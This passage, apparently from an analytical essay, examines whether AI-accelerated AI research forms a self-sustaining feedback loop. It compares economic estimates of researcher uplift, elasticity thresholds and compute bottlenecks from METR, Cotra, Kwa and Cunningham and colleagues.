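The headcounts include staff who do no research, and the paper assumes that AI contributed no labour in those years. That assumption was reasonable for the period, but the estimates therefore describe laboratories before coding agents became useful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

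Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach that avoids choosing a value for σ. In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in AI capabilities
- the percentage rise in capabilities for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency

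One estimate sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. It measures capabilities as *e* raised to the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5%. The loop then sustains itself if a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 0.15%. This means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

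To see how close the real figure is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think even 9% is too high, because the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate and labour is only one part of research effort. In September they concluded that the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

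The average may not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and they give very different thresholds even if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
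|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, frontier-scale models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% |

At 9% per point, the loop would already sustain itself under the highest estimate but would fall far short under the lowest. The paper describes its calibration as very rough. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the most uncertain link was the extent to which better models speed up algorithmic progress. That link is also the one that depends on how much research AI can check or judge.

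### From eightfold code to researcher uplift

Writing on METR's site in July, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor that Anthropic had counted. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't speed up the other half. If coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

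The answer depends very little on how well extra code can replace other work, which is a different σ from the one between labour and compute.

| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will write it quickly and spend the time they save elsewhere, so an eightfold rise in code implies a very large speed-up in coding. If it is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same rise. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding nearly cancel. This is partly luck, since they cancel exactly when code output rises by *e*², or about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

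The conclusion is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowered Kwa's figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code also tends to be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI, and a middle value of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers also use AI to produce code they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their experiments. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, and half of what remains after adjusting for length isn't worth having, useful code has risen only 2.2-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.5.

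A 1.3-fold speed-up of the work outside coding would instead raise the original 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed.

Kwa then used a formula from Greenblatt in which research progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 would speed up research by 1.77 times, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. In July he thought this could happen within a year or so. METR reported a doubling of progress at Anthropic in November, but that figure covers the overall pace of model improvement, which is harder to double than the pace of research alone.

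### From doubled progress back to labour

The day after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring uplift from the measured acceleration. Hers is the only one of the four estimates that uses the assessment.

Models improve because algorithms get better and training runs get larger. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. If each source used to supply half, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumed a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, in which output is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as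 much labour.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after months at the higher pace, keeping up the same speed takes more labour. She estimated that the uplift needed by November was perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She meant that everyone at Anthropic would have to do everything ten times faster, including reading and talking, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff.

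The chain is easy to follow but sensitive to its assumptions, as the next table shows. The table is based on the assumptions that algorithms used to supply half of all progress, that AI caused all of the acceleration, and that labour and compute have equal weight. It leaves out her last step.

| Overall acceleration | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed if σ = 1 | Labour uplift needed if σ = 0.5 |
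|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | Impossible |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | Impossible |

The first and last rows are the ends of METR's range of plausible values, and the uplifts they imply differ by a factor of ten even when σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could have produced the central figure. Readers who trust METR's measurement and its view that AI was the main cause can take this as evidence that compute is easier to replace than sceptics think. If they are confident that σ is low, they may instead suspect that the measurement is too high or that something else caused the acceleration. The conflict would also disappear if AI improved the choice of experiments, because the same compute would then yield more.

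Cotra noted that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match only weakly supports the chain, which could have produced almost any number from 3 to 25. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

Her essay then warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The diminishing returns in her own argument work against this. If headcount and experiment compute each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, research effort triples too. To keep algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace indefinitely, research effort would instead have to grow 3^2.5-fold, or 15.6-fold, a year. With equal weights on labour and compute and σ = 1, total labour would have to grow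 81-fold a year. Since the human part only triples, uplift would have to grow 27-fold a year. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a twelvefold one in October, which is growth of less than sevenfold a year. On these numbers the acceleration would eventually fade, though diminishing returns may take years to have their full effect.

### Those who expect a limit and those who don't

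Sceptics differ about what will slow the loop. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction. He thinks models will become central to their own development, but that more agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

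Cunningham and colleagues describe another way compute could limit the loop, through the final training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some algorithms help only very large models. In an extreme version, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The loop would then stop until the laboratory had enough compute for a bigger run. But they point out that laboratories may have found methods suited to large models simply because their computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find other methods.

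Chips, power and money may also become harder to get. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

On the other side, METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though with little confidence. In a July note, Whitfill and Cunningham had already said that the evidence for any one bottleneck wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors leads to a singularity, or unlimited growth,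 within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, including the parts that are hardest to check, which many sceptics doubt will happen soon.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. METR looked one year ahead at a company that keeps buying chips, and Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year raises effective research input by about 1.6 times even without more labour. Whitfill and Wu's conditions describe a laboratory whose hardware stays fixed. Limited compute could therefore stop a loop that ran on software alone, even if it did not slow Anthropic down by late 2027.

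Better data would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To measure σ, a laboratory could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour multiplies output by 1.41 if σ = 1 and by 1.33 if σ = 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the labour would widen the gap, to 3.2 against 1.8.
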